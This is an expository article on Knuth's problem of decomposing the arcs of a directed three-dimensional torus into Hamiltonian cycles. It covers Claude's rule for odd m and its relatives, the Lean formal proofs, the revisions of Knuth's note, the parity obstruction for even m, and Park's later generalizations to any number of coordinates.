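where ε(j) counts how many of the conditions j = m−1 and j = 2 hold. The clock has step −2 and the total carry is 2, so the criterion requires m to be odd. This is the only place where the proof needs that assumption.

The table shows the order in which cycle 1 visits layer 0 for m = 5. Each row continues from the one above, and the last vertex leads back to 000.

| Round | j = 0 | j = 3 | j = 1 | j = 4 | j = 2 |
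|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 032 | 014 | 041 | 122 |
| 1 | 203 | 230 | 212 | 244 | 320 |
| 2 | 401 | 433 | 410 | 442 | 023 |
| 3 | 104 | 131 | 113 | 140 | 221 |
| 4 | 302 | 334 | 311 | 343 | 424 |

The value of i goes up by 1 after the vertex with j = 4 and again after the vertex with j = 2. Each round therefore starts with i two higher than in the previous round, and i takes the values 0, 2, 4, 1 and 3 in the first column.

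For even m, the clock of cycle 1 splits into the even and the odd values of j. One of the two carries falls on an even value and the other on an odd one. Park's count for split clocks then gives two loops, each with m³/2 vertices. For m = 4, Exocija's rule produces four loops in total, compared with ten for Claude's.

### Its close relatives

The calculation also covers many similar rules. Suppose layer 0 has "201" at A different values of j and "021" at the rest, while layer m−1 has "102" at B values of j and "120" at the rest. Each cycle still enters every vertex once, and the clocks stay the same. The total carries modulo m become −A for cycle 0, A + B for cycle 1 and −B for cycle 2. For odd m, the rule therefore works exactly when A, B and A + B each share no factor greater than 1 with m. This depends only on how many values of j the rule singles out in each layer, not on which ones.

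A Claude-like rule can select any subset of three groups of values: 0, m−1 and those in between. That gives eight possible selections in each of the two layers, or 64 rules. For m = 3, 18 of them are valid. For any odd m, the three total carries in each of these rules are ±1, ±2 or ±4 modulo m, so all 18 work for every odd m. Renaming the coordinates so that the rule still tests i or j gives 72 different decompositions. This proves Knuth's assertion for nearly a tenth of the 760.

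Park's rule for odd m is one of the 18 in different notation. Park changes the strings in layers 0 and 1 and tests whether k = 0. Renaming Park's i, j and k as k, i and j, lowering the new k by 1 and renumbering the cycles gives Exocija's rule, except that the test in layer 0 is j = 0 instead of j = m−1. This difference is harmless for odd m, but for even m it puts both carries of cycle 1 on even values of j, and the cycle splits into m + 2 loops instead of two.

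### Rotating the coordinates

None of the 760 rules has the rotational symmetry that Claude looked for in exploration 27. Knuth attributes this to how the rules depend on i, j and s. He was surprised to find that 136 of the 760 small decompositions still generalize to every odd m after a rotation that turns ijk into jki. None of them generalizes in all three orientations.

Rotating the coordinates of a valid decomposition always gives another valid one on the same grid, but the rotated rule may no longer be Claude-like. One rotation of Exocija's rule turns its test on j into a test on i, which the definition allows, and the other turns it into a test on k. With m = 5, vertices 014 and 023 both have i = 0, a middle value of j and s = 0, so every Claude-like rule gives them the same string. But k is m−1 at the first and a middle value at the second, so a rule that tests k can give them different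 strings. For m = 3, the only middle value is 1, so knowing whether i, j and s are 0, m−1 or in between is enough to determine k. Stretching the rotated m = 3 decomposition therefore produces a different rule on the larger grid from the rotated one.

### How rare Claude's find was

Knuth remarks that Claude found one of hundreds of solutions "by deducing where to look". If rules that differ only in how the cycles are numbered count as one, there are about 1.7 × 10²⁰ Claude-like rules and at most 760 of them work, so guessing would almost certainly have failed.

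Many of the rules that work for m = 3 also work for larger odd m. By exploration 18, Claude could find solutions for m = 3 quickly. It could have used Knuth's recipe to extend each one to m = 5 and m = 7 and tested the results. If the search favoured no particular kind of solution, about one in six would have passed, and a few dozen attempts would almost certainly have given a rule for odd m.

The hard part was therefore to see how to extend a solution for m = 3 to larger grids, which Claude managed only in its last two explorations. Its final program treats all the middle layers alike and has special cases only for layers 0 and m−1. Knuth's recipe extends a cycle in the same way.

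Knuth wondered whether Claude's decomposition was the "nicest" of the 760. He looked at several others and found none he thought nicer. He wrote this before adding Exocija's rule and left it unchanged afterwards, although he admits that a careful look through all 760 would have led him to number 369. Exocija's rule is arguably nicer, because it tests one coordinate instead of two and all three of its return maps have j as their clock. Two of Claude's return maps need relabelling before they take that form.

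## The Lean proof and the revisions of Knuth's note

Knuth revised his note three times in March 2026. Before the second revision, Kim Morrison posted a version of Knuth's proof for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. This check was useful because Knuth's text contained several slips and gave a full argument only for cycle 0.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. It rejects a proof with a missing case, even if that case seems obvious. Most authors build on mathlib, a shared library that covers modular arithmetic and permutations.

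An author can leave a gap by writing `sorry` in place of a proof. Lean then gives a warning, and the command `#print axioms` shows that the theorem depends on the gap. A complete proof usually needs only Lean's three standard axioms. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a much larger proof that meets this standard. One of Park's later Lean theorems also depends on 18 finite checks, for m = 4, 6 and 8.

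The kernel does not check whether a theorem expresses what its author meant, so a person still has to read the definitions. If the definition of a decomposition left out the requirement that each cycle is a single loop, for example, the assignment with "012" at every vertex would satisfy it. Lean would then accept a valid proof of a theorem other than the intended one.

### The problem in Lean

Google DeepMind's Lean file, mentioned earlier for its definition of a decomposition, stores each vertex as three numbers modulo m. In a similar style, the odd case takes only a few lines:

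```lean
def bump {m : ℕ} (b : Fin 3) (v : Fin 3 → ZMod m) : Fin 3 → ZMod m :=
  Function.update v b (v b + 1)

theorem odd_case (m : ℕ) (hodd : Odd m) (hm : 1 < m) :
    ∃ σ : Fin 3 → Equiv.Perm (Fin 3 → ZMod m),
      (∀ c, (σ c).IsCycle) ∧
      ∀ (v : Fin 3 → ZMod m) (b : Fin 3), ∃! c, σ c v = bump b v := by
  sorry
```

`ZMod m` is the set of integers modulo m, so adding 1 to m−1 gives 0. `Fin 3` contains 0, 1 and 2, which label both the coordinates and the cycles. As in DeepMind's definition, the theorem requires three single-cycle permutations, and its last condition specifies that each arc belongs to exactly one of them. The word `sorry` marks the missing proof.

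In mathlib, a permutation can be a cycle even if it leaves some points fixed, so DeepMind's definition also requires the permutation to move every vertex. In the version above, the last condition ensures this. At each vertex, a different cycle must bump each of the three coordinates, so every cycle bumps one of them, and for m > 1 a bump always leads to a different vertex.

This theorem establishes only that a decomposition exists, so it could be proved with Exocija's simpler rule just as well as with Claude's. To check Claude's rule, one has to define it in Lean and show that its three cycles form a decomposition.

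### Morrison's proof

Morrison posted the formal proof on 4 March in the GitHub repository kim-em/KnuthClaudeLean. Knuth learned of it from Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works with Lean. In the revision of 6 March, Knuth wrote that Morrison had "quickly formalized my proof that Claude's construction is correct". Knuth does not credit Morrison with checking the count of 760 rules or any result for even m, and he does not mention any help from AI with the formalization.

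A formal version of Knuth's argument has to fill in steps that his text leaves to the reader. For example, in the block with i = 0, he writes that j increases until the cycle reaches a certain vertex. In Lean, a natural way to prove this is by induction on the number of bumps:

1. After the k-bump in layer 0, the cycle is at 0(m−k)(k+1), in layer 1.
2. Suppose that t steps later it is at 0(m−k+t)(k+1), in layer t+1. If t < m−2, this is a middle layer. Since i = 0, the cycle bumps j, which gives the same formula with t+1 in place of t.
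3. At t = m−2, the vertex is 0(m−k−2)(k+1), in layer m−1, where the cycle bumps k.

The second step also needs a proof that t+1 is neither 0 nor m−1 modulo m. A human reader sees this at once, but Lean requires an argument that connects ordinary inequalities with arithmetic modulo m.

The gaps are larger for cycles 1 and 2, whose layer-0 vertices Knuth lists without proof. A Lean proof of the whole construction has to include the missing argument for both cycles and every odd m.

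When Morrison posted the proof, the latest version of Knuth's note was dated 2 March and still contained all the slips described below. Lean would have rejected any step that relied on a false statement, so the formal proof is good evidence that the slips did not invalidate the result.

The blog AI Beat (2026) describes another Lean proof, by Mikito Iwamasa, from mid-March. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote theorems and lemmas, and when Lean reported errors, other AI agents repaired the failed steps one at a time. A separate tool, the Axiom Lean Engine, then verified the result. The blog is unreliable on the mathematics, since it confuses Claude's final rule with the Gray code from exploration 4. Park also formalized a different construction in Lean.

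### The versions of the note

Knuth dated the note 28 February and wrote that he had learned of the solution "yesterday", which puts Stappers's message on 27 February. By 2 March the note was five pages long and contained the story of the search, the C program, the proof for cycle 0, the classification and the appendix on the other two cycles. The later revisions left this structure alone:

| Revision | Additions | Corrections |
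|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Postscripts on Morrison's proof, Exocija's rule and even m; a farewell to readers; nine more references | Missing parentheses in the C program |
| 16 March | Nothing substantial | "m+1" changed to "m−1" in the appendix; small changes of wording |

In the farewell, headed "Over And Out", Knuth asks readers to work with one another and stop writing to him about the problem, so that he can return to his book.

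The additions left the note inconsistent. Its main text still says the problem is open for even m, while a postscript written by 6 March announces a solution. A reader who stops before the postscripts misses this, which may be why DeepMind's Lean file and AI Beat both describe the even case as open.

### Why the slips are harmless

In the version of 2 March, two of the three lines of C that choose a direction string lack a closing parenthesis. The first reads

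```c
if (s == 0) d = (j == m-1? "012" : "210";
```

A C compiler rejects this line, so the error could not have produced a wrong answer. Adding the parenthesis just before the semicolon gives the intended rule. The error also did not affect the tests up to m = 101, because Stappers ran Claude's original Python program, and Knuth's C version came later.

Knuth also rewrote one test on 6 March. In layer m−1, the earlier program chose "120" if i > 0 and "210" otherwise. The new one chooses "210" if i = 0 and "120" otherwise. Since i is never negative, both versions make the same choice at every vertex.

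The slip in the appendix, "m+1" for "m−1" in the instructions for cycle 1, looks more serious. It extended the i-bumps to layer m−1, contradicting the next two instructions, which call for k or j there. Following the misprinted instruction in that layer would make cycle 1 bump j in layer 0 and i everywhere else. Each return would then take (i, j) to (i−1, j+1), and the cycle would close after m² steps. For m = 3, it would run 000, 010, 110, 210, 220, 020, 120, 100, 200 and back to 000, missing 18 of the 27 vertices.

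But Knuth's list of layer-0 vertices in the same appendix was already correct. It goes from 000 to (−2)11, which is 311 for m = 5, while the misprinted instruction would lead to 410. The C program also has the right range, so the mistake affected only one line of the description.

The revision of 16 March left two slips uncorrected. The first is the misprinted vertex in the proof for cycle 0, described earlier. The second is in a remark about "136 of the 760 generalizable 3×3×3 cycles", where "cycles" should be "decompositions", since each of the 760 is made of three cycles. Neither slip affects the theorem, because the list of vertices right after the misprint is correct and the wrong word is in an aside.

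### Who did what

News reports often credit the whole solution to Claude, but it took several people and a model:

| Contributor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Knuth | The problem and the solution for m = 3 |
| Stappers | Separate solutions for each m from 4 to 16; the session with Claude |
| Claude | The rule for odd m, with tests for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 |
| Stappers | Tests of the rule for every odd m from 3 to 101 |
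| Knuth | The proof for every odd m and the classification of similar rules |
| Morrison | The formal check in Lean |

AI Beat argues that Claude "could not" have produced a proof, but the record shows only that it did not. Stappers asked Claude for a decomposition, and Knuth does not mention anyone asking it to prove the rule afterwards. AI Beat also reports that the same model wrote lemmas for a complete formal proof in Iwamasa's project about two weeks later. That undercuts the blog's claim, but Knuth's argument was already online, so it doesn't show that Claude could have found a proof unaided in February.

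### Knuth's reaction

Knuth opens the note with "Shock! Shock!" and admits he will have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days". He was pleased that his conjecture had a nice solution and welcomed the "dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving". Near the end of the original text, he suggests that the spirit of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, is probably proud of the shared name, and he closes with "Hats off to Claude!"

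Knuth's praise was for a particular piece of work, and he also reported the restarts, the lost results and the failure on even m. In the farewell, he wrote that he was better qualified to tell stories about subjects other than language models. He also wrote that it was good to know about Morrison's check because he had been getting "more errorprone lately".

Knuth (2026) announced the episode in *Recent News* on his website, under the heading "'AI' greatly surprised me for the first time". In May he reported that GPT-5.4, with coaching from Stappers and Tomas Rokicki, had found three improvements to *Signed Skeletons*, a note he had written in 2020. The same page describes a serious bug in SPIDERS, a program Knuth had put online about 25 years earlier. Soojin Nam found the bug with Claude's help and told Knuth how to fix it.

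### The lecture of December 2026

Knuth devoted his 30th annual Christmas lecture, "Claude and The Art of Computer Programming", to the subject on 3 December 2026. Stanford University's *Donald Knuth’s Annual Christmas Lecture 2026* (2026), the event's registration page, announced a report on AI tools based on his experience writing and revising his books. Its abstract describes the tools as "unthinkable five years ago and unreliable a year ago" but now "amazingly helpful". This endorsement is much broader than the one in the note, which concerned a single problem.

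According to Faisal, Knuth told the story of the grid problem much as he had in February. He also showed the audience a printout of a reprimand he had sent to Stephen Wolfram, the creator of Mathematica, who had asked him to debug a program written by a GPT model. Knuth said that, like most people, he had felt the world shift under his feet in December 2025, about two months before Claude found the rule.

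Much of the lecture dealt with an unwelcome increase in error reports from readers using AI, which began in about May 2026. Knuth has long paid readers $2.56 for each error they find in his books. Faisal writes that single emails listed 17 errors, then 91, then more than 200, and that on some days 300 reports arrived. In *Moratorium*, Knuth (2026) attributes the increase to language models in general, which have made his readers more productive, whereas the headline of Faisal's article blames Claude.

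That notice says Knuth will not look at reports sent after 25 November until he has posted an updated list of known errors for the book concerned. Random samples suggested that most of the recent reports repeated earlier ones. Knuth still insists on verifying every correction himself, which takes time he no longer has. Some of the reports go beyond misprints. He told the audience that in one case an AI agent had found a deeper error in one of his proofs and suggested how to repair it.

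## Even values of m and later constructions

Claude's rule fails for every even m, and by a parity argument, exchanging arcs between two cycles at a time can never fix it. Other people using other models solved the even case about a week after Knuth dated his note. By September 2026, Park had extended the result to grids with any number of coordinates.

### How the three cycles break up

The return maps show that all three cycles split when m is even, because a step of 2 reaches only half of the positions. For m = 4, the shorter loop of cycle 0 is the eight-vertex route traced earlier, from 000 through 022 and back to 000.

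For any even m, this loop contains the m/2 layer-0 vertices with i = 0 and even j, so its length is m²/2. The rest of cycle 0 forms a second loop.

In cycle 1, the layer-0 vertices with even i and those with odd i lie on separate loops. Those with even i lie on one loop if m is a multiple of 4, and on two otherwise.

In cycle 2, the layer-0 vertices with odd i form a closed loop in each of the m−1 rows with j < m−1. The remaining layer-0 vertices form two more loops, one through the rows with even j and one through the rows with odd j.

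| Cycle | Loops for even m | Their lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | m²/2 and m³ − m²/2 |
| 1, odd i | m/2 | m² each |
| 1, even i | 1 or 2 | m³/2, or m³/4 each |
| 2 | m + 1 | m²/2 for m−1 of them, then m³/4 and m³/4 + m²/2 |

The three cycles together have 10 loops for m = 4, 14 for m = 6 and 16 for m = 8. The total is even for every even m, so it is never three, the number of loops in a decomposition.

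### Exchanges and parity

One way to improve an assignment is to let two cycles trade arcs at some of the vertices. After the trade, each cycle must still enter every vertex once, which limits the choice of vertices. To find a suitable set for cycles 0 and 1, one can start at a vertex v, follow cycle 0 for one step, and then go backwards along the arc by which cycle 1 enters the vertex just reached. This leads to another vertex in the same layer as v. Repeating the two steps eventually leads back to v, and the two cycles can trade arcs at all the vertices visited in that layer. Park calls such trades Kempe swaps, after an old technique in graph colouring.

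When m = 4 and every vertex has "012", each cycle consists of 16 loops of length 4. Starting from 000, cycle 0 goes to 100, which cycle 1 enters from 130. Repeating these steps gives the vertices 000, 130, 220 and 310. After the trade, cycle 0 bumps j at these four vertices and i everywhere else. This joins its four loops with k = 0 into one loop of length 16, so cycle 0 now has 13 loops. The same happens to cycle 1, and the total across the three cycles falls from 48 to 42.

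The total can never become odd this way. Park's proof uses the sign of a permutation. The sign is +1 if producing the permutation takes an even number of swaps of two items, and −1 if it takes an odd number. A loop through L items takes L−1 swaps, so a permutation of m³ vertices with c loops takes m³ − c swaps.

Suppose the trade involves L vertices, in the order found above. Afterwards, cycle 1 goes from each vertex to where it used to go from the next one, and cycle 0 goes from each vertex to where it used to go from the previous one. Each change is a cyclic shift of the same L vertices, which takes L−1 swaps, so either both signs change or neither does. The product of the three signs therefore stays the same. For a given m, this product has one value when the total number of loops is odd and the opposite value when it is even, so the trade can't change whether the total is odd or even.

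With "012" everywhere, there are 3m² loops in total, a number that is odd or even as m is. A sequence of exchanges may therefore reach three loops if m is odd, but no sequence can if m is even.

Claude's rule belongs to the family that exchanges can reach from "012". Two cycles can always trade arcs on a whole layer, so each layer can first get its most common string:

1. In layer 0, cycles 0 and 2 trade everywhere, which gives "210". They then trade back where j = m−1, which gives "012" there.
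2. In each middle layer, cycles 0 and 1 trade everywhere, which gives "102". Cycles 0 and 2 then trade where i = m−1, which gives "201" there.
3. In layer m−1, cycles 0 and 1 trade everywhere and then cycles 1 and 2 do, which gives "120". Cycles 0 and 1 then trade where i = 0, which gives "210" there.

The partial trades are allowed because the two cycles being traded bump the two coordinates that the condition doesn't involve. In layer 0, for example, the backwards-and-forwards walk changes i and k but not j. The whole rule takes 2m + 1 exchanges, so for even m its total number of loops is even, and further exchanges cannot bring that number to three.

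The argument applies to many rules besides Claude's. If some cycle always bumps the same coordinate in a layer, the other two must divide their bumps according to the value of that coordinate, as described earlier for exploration 30. Exchanges can produce every such layer, so a decomposition for even m needs at least one layer in which no cycle always bumps the same coordinate. The pattern that led Claude to its solution for odd m therefore could not have worked for even m.

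For even m, Reitbauer's simpler rule produces four loops, because only cycle 1 splits, into two. Park later measured the number of loops beyond one per cycle, calling it the "cycle excess". When m is even, this excess is always odd for assignments in this family, so Reitbauer's rule has the minimum possible excess of 1.

### Park's rule for odd m

Park built a rule for odd m directly from exchanges, starting with "012" everywhere. Only five are needed:

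1. Cycles 0 and 1 trade in layer 0 where k = 0.
2. Cycles 0 and 2 trade in all of layer 0.
3. Cycles 0 and 1 trade in all of layer 0.
4. Cycles 0 and 1 trade in layer 1 where k = 0.
5. Cycles 0 and 2 trade in all of layer 1.

The result is "021" in layer 0 if k = 0 and "120" if not, "201" in layer 1 if k = 0 and "210" if not, and "012" in all other layers. The coordinate k is the clock for all three return maps:

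| Cycle | Change in k | Change in i | Total carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | −2, but −1 if k = 0 | 1 |
| 1 | +1 | 0, but +1 if k = m−1 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | +2, but 0 if k = 0 | −2 |

By the clock-and-carry criterion, cycles 0 and 1 are Hamiltonian for every m, and cycle 2 is Hamiltonian for odd m. For even m, cycle 2 splits into m + 2 loops, so the total across all three cycles is m + 4, which is even, as the parity argument requires.

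The parity argument means that a decomposition for even m has to come from changes that involve all three cycles at once. It does not rule out even m, and Stappers already had solutions for every even m from 4 to 16.

### How the even case was settled

Claude had found separate solutions for m = 4, 6 and 8 during the first session but got stuck when Stappers asked it to continue. On 2 March, Stappers had Claude Opus 4.6 work on the even case again for about four hours. Knuth quotes Stappers's account that Claude made some progress but did not find a full solution. Claude's final program set up part of a layered construction similar to the one for odd m, then searched for the rest. Claude spent most of the last part of the session speeding up this search instead of looking for a general rule.

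Stappers eventually suggested CP-SAT, a constraint solver in Google's open-source OR-Tools. It can require that a chosen set of arcs form a single circuit, a condition that had been hard to handle with simulated annealing and backtracking. CP-SAT found solutions for individual grids in seconds, but they were still only lists of strings, as in the first session.

The parity argument probably explains part of the difficulty with even m. A program that starts from the pattern for odd m has to break it in at least one layer, and small repairs between two cycles don't help. Knuth doesn't indicate that Claude or Stappers knew this.

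On 4 March, Ho Boon Suan, a friend of Knuth's in Singapore, reported that OpenAI's gpt-5.3-codex had written a program that produced decompositions for even m ≥ 8. Ho had tested it for all even m from 8 to 200 and for various even values between 400 and 2,000. The largest grid has 8 billion vertices. These tests were stronger evidence than Stappers's run for odd m, but Ho thought a proof by hand would be much harder because the pattern was "way more complex".

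Ho then gave the program to OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.4 Pro and asked for a rigorous proof for every even m ≥ 8, some insight into why the program works, and any simpler constructions. The model returned a 14-page paper that Ho did not have to edit. Knuth called it "apparently flawless", a more cautious verdict than he gave his own proof for odd m. Together with the known solutions for m = 4 and m = 6, the new proof completed the answer to Knuth's question.

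Keston Aquino-Michaels found another solution at about the same time, using GPT and Claude as two agents that shared data. It includes a new decomposition for odd m and one for even m that Knuth describes as "considerably simpler" than Ho's. *Completing Claude's Cycles*, a 20-page paper, analyses how the two agents worked together, and Knuth thought this analysis might matter for other problems. He announced all these results in the revision of 6 March.

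Later that month, Park published a proof for every m ≥ 3, with a Lean formalization. Park's rule for even m ≥ 6, called Route E, uses "012" throughout layers 3 and above. In layer 1 the choice depends on whether i = 0, and in layer 2 on whether j = 0. Layer 0 uses "120" at most of its vertices, with exceptions along a few lines that depend on the remainder when m is divided by 6. Park handles m = 4 with an explicit list.

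The return maps of Route E usually add the same fixed amounts. Park therefore follows each cycle between successive visits to a chosen line of m vertices. For m = 6, cycle 2 visits the six vertices of its line in the order 0, 1, 5, 4, 3, 2. The stretches between these visits take 1, 5, 6, 6, 6 and 12 returns. They add up to 36, so the cycle passes through all 36 vertices of layer 0.

With the simplest choice of lines of exceptions, cycles 0 and 2 are Hamiltonian for every even m ≥ 6, but cycle 1 splits into three loops if m leaves remainder 4 when divided by 6. For m = 10, one loop meets the chosen line at 0, 2, 5, 8, another at 1, 4, 7, and the third at 3, 6, 9. Park had to add another line of exceptions to join the loops.

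### A simpler even rule

In September 2026, Park published a much simpler rule for even m. Only one layer needs any tests, and every other layer has the same string at all its vertices. Park allows the special layer to go anywhere. If it is layer 0 and m is not a multiple of 3, the rule is as follows, using the first line that applies:

| Layer | Vertices | String |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 000, and those where no coordinate is 0 | "012" |
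| s = 0 | 01(m−1), (m−1)01, 1(m−1)0 | "201" |
| s = 0 | 0(m−1)1, 10(m−1), (m−1)10 | "120" |
| s = 0 | i = 0 | "021" |
| s = 0 | j = 0 | "210" |
| s = 0 | k = 0 | "102" |
| s = 1 | all | "120" |
| 1 < s < m | all | "201" |

In layer 0, all three cycles change which coordinate they bump, as they must by the parity argument. If m is a multiple of 6, three of the other layers have "201", one has "120", and the remaining m−5 have "012".

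The rule looks the same after rotating the coordinates. If cycle 0 bumps a coordinate at ijk, then cycle 1 bumps the next coordinate at kij, and cycle 2 bumps the one after that at jki. So it is enough to prove that cycle 0 is Hamiltonian.

Claude tried this design, with one special layer and three cycles that are rotations of each other, in exploration 27 and gave it up in exploration 29. It had used "012" in all the other layers, and with that choice no repair of the special layer can succeed. For even m, the design works if the other layers use a suitable mixture of "012", "120" and "201", so Claude's conclusion in its log that the approach was dead "entirely" was too strong.

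Cycle 0 has a short return map. In layer 0 it bumps i, except at 2m vertices where it bumps j or k. In layer 1 it bumps j, and in the other m−2 layers it bumps k. Each return therefore adds 1 to j and subtracts 2 from k, in addition to any j-bump or k-bump in layer 0. For m = 4, the layer-0 vertices come in this order:

000, 112, 220, 202, 211, 323, 031, 013, 022, 130, 103, 121, 233, 301, 310, 332

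The next return is to 000. All 16 vertices of layer 0 are in the list, so cycle 0 has length 64. By rotation, the other two cycles also have length 64.

For larger m, the proof must replace the clock in Claude's rule, which moves by 2 around m positions and so misses half of them when m is even. Park instead follows cycle 0's visits to the layer-0 vertices with k = 0, excluding 000. There are m−1 of these vertices, one for each j from 1 to m−1, and m−1 is odd.

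From all of these vertices except 1(m−1)0, cycle 0 first bumps j in layer 0. If j starts below m/2 − 1, then after m/2 returns k has gone down by m and is 0 again, while j has gone up by m/2 + 1 in total. From higher values of j, the route passes through other exceptional vertices and takes longer to come back to k = 0. For all but three starting positions, high or low, j moves m/2 + 1 places around the positions 1 to m−1, skipping 0.

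Twice m/2 + 1 is m + 2, which is 3 more than m−1. The step and the number of positions can therefore have no common factor except 3. This leaves two cases:

- If m−1 is a multiple of 3, as for m = 4 and m = 10, the regular step alone would give three loops. The three irregular moves join them into one.
- If m−1 is not a multiple of 3, as for m = 8, the regular step alone gives one loop. The irregular moves rearrange it without splitting it.

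For m = 8, the cycle visits k = 0 at j = 1, 6, 5, 3, 4, 2 and 7, then returns to j = 1. The regular step of 5 takes j from 1 to 6, 5 to 3, 4 to 2 and 2 to 7. The moves from 6 to 5, 3 to 4 and 7 to 1 are irregular. Park also shows that the stretches between these visits include every vertex of layer 0, so the cycle is Hamiltonian. Multiples of 6 need a different step and more irregular moves, but the clock again has m−1 positions.

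Park's theorem gives three Hamiltonian cycles with no arc in common for every m ≥ 3, so a network built on the grid keeps at least one of them intact if any two arcs fail. Losing three arcs can destroy all Hamiltonian cycles, for example if they are the three arcs that leave one vertex.

### Five and seven coordinates

Knuth's question extends to grids with more coordinates. A grid with n coordinates has mⁿ vertices and n arcs out of each, and the task is to divide the arcs among n Hamiltonian cycles. The layers and return maps work as before, but each layer has mⁿ⁻¹ vertices.

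The case of five coordinates and odd m came first, in April. In *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 5-torus for odd modulus*, Park (2026) used a single special layer and a rotation, much like the even rule above. The choice of string in the special layer depends only on which of the five coordinates are 0, after a shift that makes the layer's coordinate sum 0. Seven strings and their rotations cover all the possibilities. The five cycles are rotations of one another, so only one return map needs to be analyzed.

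For m ≥ 5, Park tracks the return map's successive visits to a set of m(m−1) vertices. These visits form a single loop, and the steps between them add up to m⁴, the size of a layer. For m = 3, the paper prints the 81-vertex return cycle. The proof halves m−1, which requires m to be odd, but Park does not claim that even m is impossible.

In May, Park (2026) proved the corresponding result for seven coordinates in *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 7-torus at odd modulus via root-flat certificates*. For odd m ≥ 7, the construction uses seven types of move, and each layer assigns one type to each cycle. A cycle is Hamiltonian if the number of times it is assigned each type satisfies a few conditions on common factors with m. The order of the layers does not matter, so the problem reduces to filling in a 7×7 table of counts.

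This method cannot handle m = 3 or m = 5. One type of move leaves a certain coordinate of the return map unchanged, while the other six lower it by 1. A cycle that never used the first type would lower this coordinate m times in every return, leaving it unchanged modulo m, so the cycle could not reach every vertex. All seven cycles therefore need the first type at least once, but in these two cases there are fewer than seven layers to supply it. A computer search found explicit tables for both cases. Their return cycles have 729 and 15,625 vertices and were checked in Lean because checking them by hand would be impractical.

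### Any number of coordinates

Later in May, Park proved that a decomposition exists for every odd m and two or more coordinates. The first proof combined the constructions for 2, 3, 5 and 7 coordinates with ways of building larger cases from smaller ones. In June, Park's *Short Second Proof of the Odd-Modulus Directed Torus Hamilton Decomposition Theorem* (2026) replaced most of this with one operation that adds a coordinate at a time.

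For three cycles, the operation starts from a ring of m vertices, with three parallel arcs from each vertex to the next. Each cycle goes round the ring on its own arcs. The operation then gives every vertex a second coordinate z and marks one of the three cycles at each vertex of the ring. A marked cycle raises z by 1 on its next step, and the other two leave z unchanged. Each trip round the ring therefore raises a cycle's z by its number of marks, so the cycle passes through all m² vertices if that number shares no factor with m. For m = 3, marking each cycle once is enough. A second split of the same kind separates the two arcs that are still parallel and gives Knuth's grid.

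The parity problem returns here in a different form. There are m marks, one for each vertex of the ring, to divide among the three cycles. If m is even, each cycle needs an odd number of marks, which is impossible because the sum of three odd numbers is odd.

Park credits GPT-5.5 Pro with the idea of splitting coordinates. The model's first rule for choosing marks was too general, and a small counterexample for m = 3 led to the correct one.

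In the September paper, Park completed the even case by proving that a decomposition exists for every m ≥ 3 and every number of coordinates from 2 upwards. If the number of coordinates is even, the marks add up as required, because the sum of an even number of odd numbers is even. If it is odd and at least 7, Park starts with one of the cycles broken into two loops, which makes the total number of loops even. The splits can then be carried out, and a final change to three of the cycles joins the extra loop to the rest.

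That final change affects m³ − m² − 4m + 7 vertices, regardless of the number of coordinates. With seven coordinates and m = 4, that is 39 of the 16,384 vertices. The three corrected cycles come from the simple even rule above, which is why Park needed a new construction for a case already solved in March. This method requires more than five coordinates, so the five-coordinate case has a separate construction.

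Park used GPT-6-Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra extensively for the even case, and reports having personally chosen the research direction and proof strategy. The complete theorem has a Lean formalization. It relies on Lean's three standard axioms and 106 finite computations run by compiled code, so accepting it requires trusting Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. These computations cover particular small grids, and the general arguments for even m do not need them. The formal proof also takes a different approach in places. For example, for three coordinates and even m, it uses Route E from March instead of the simpler rule.
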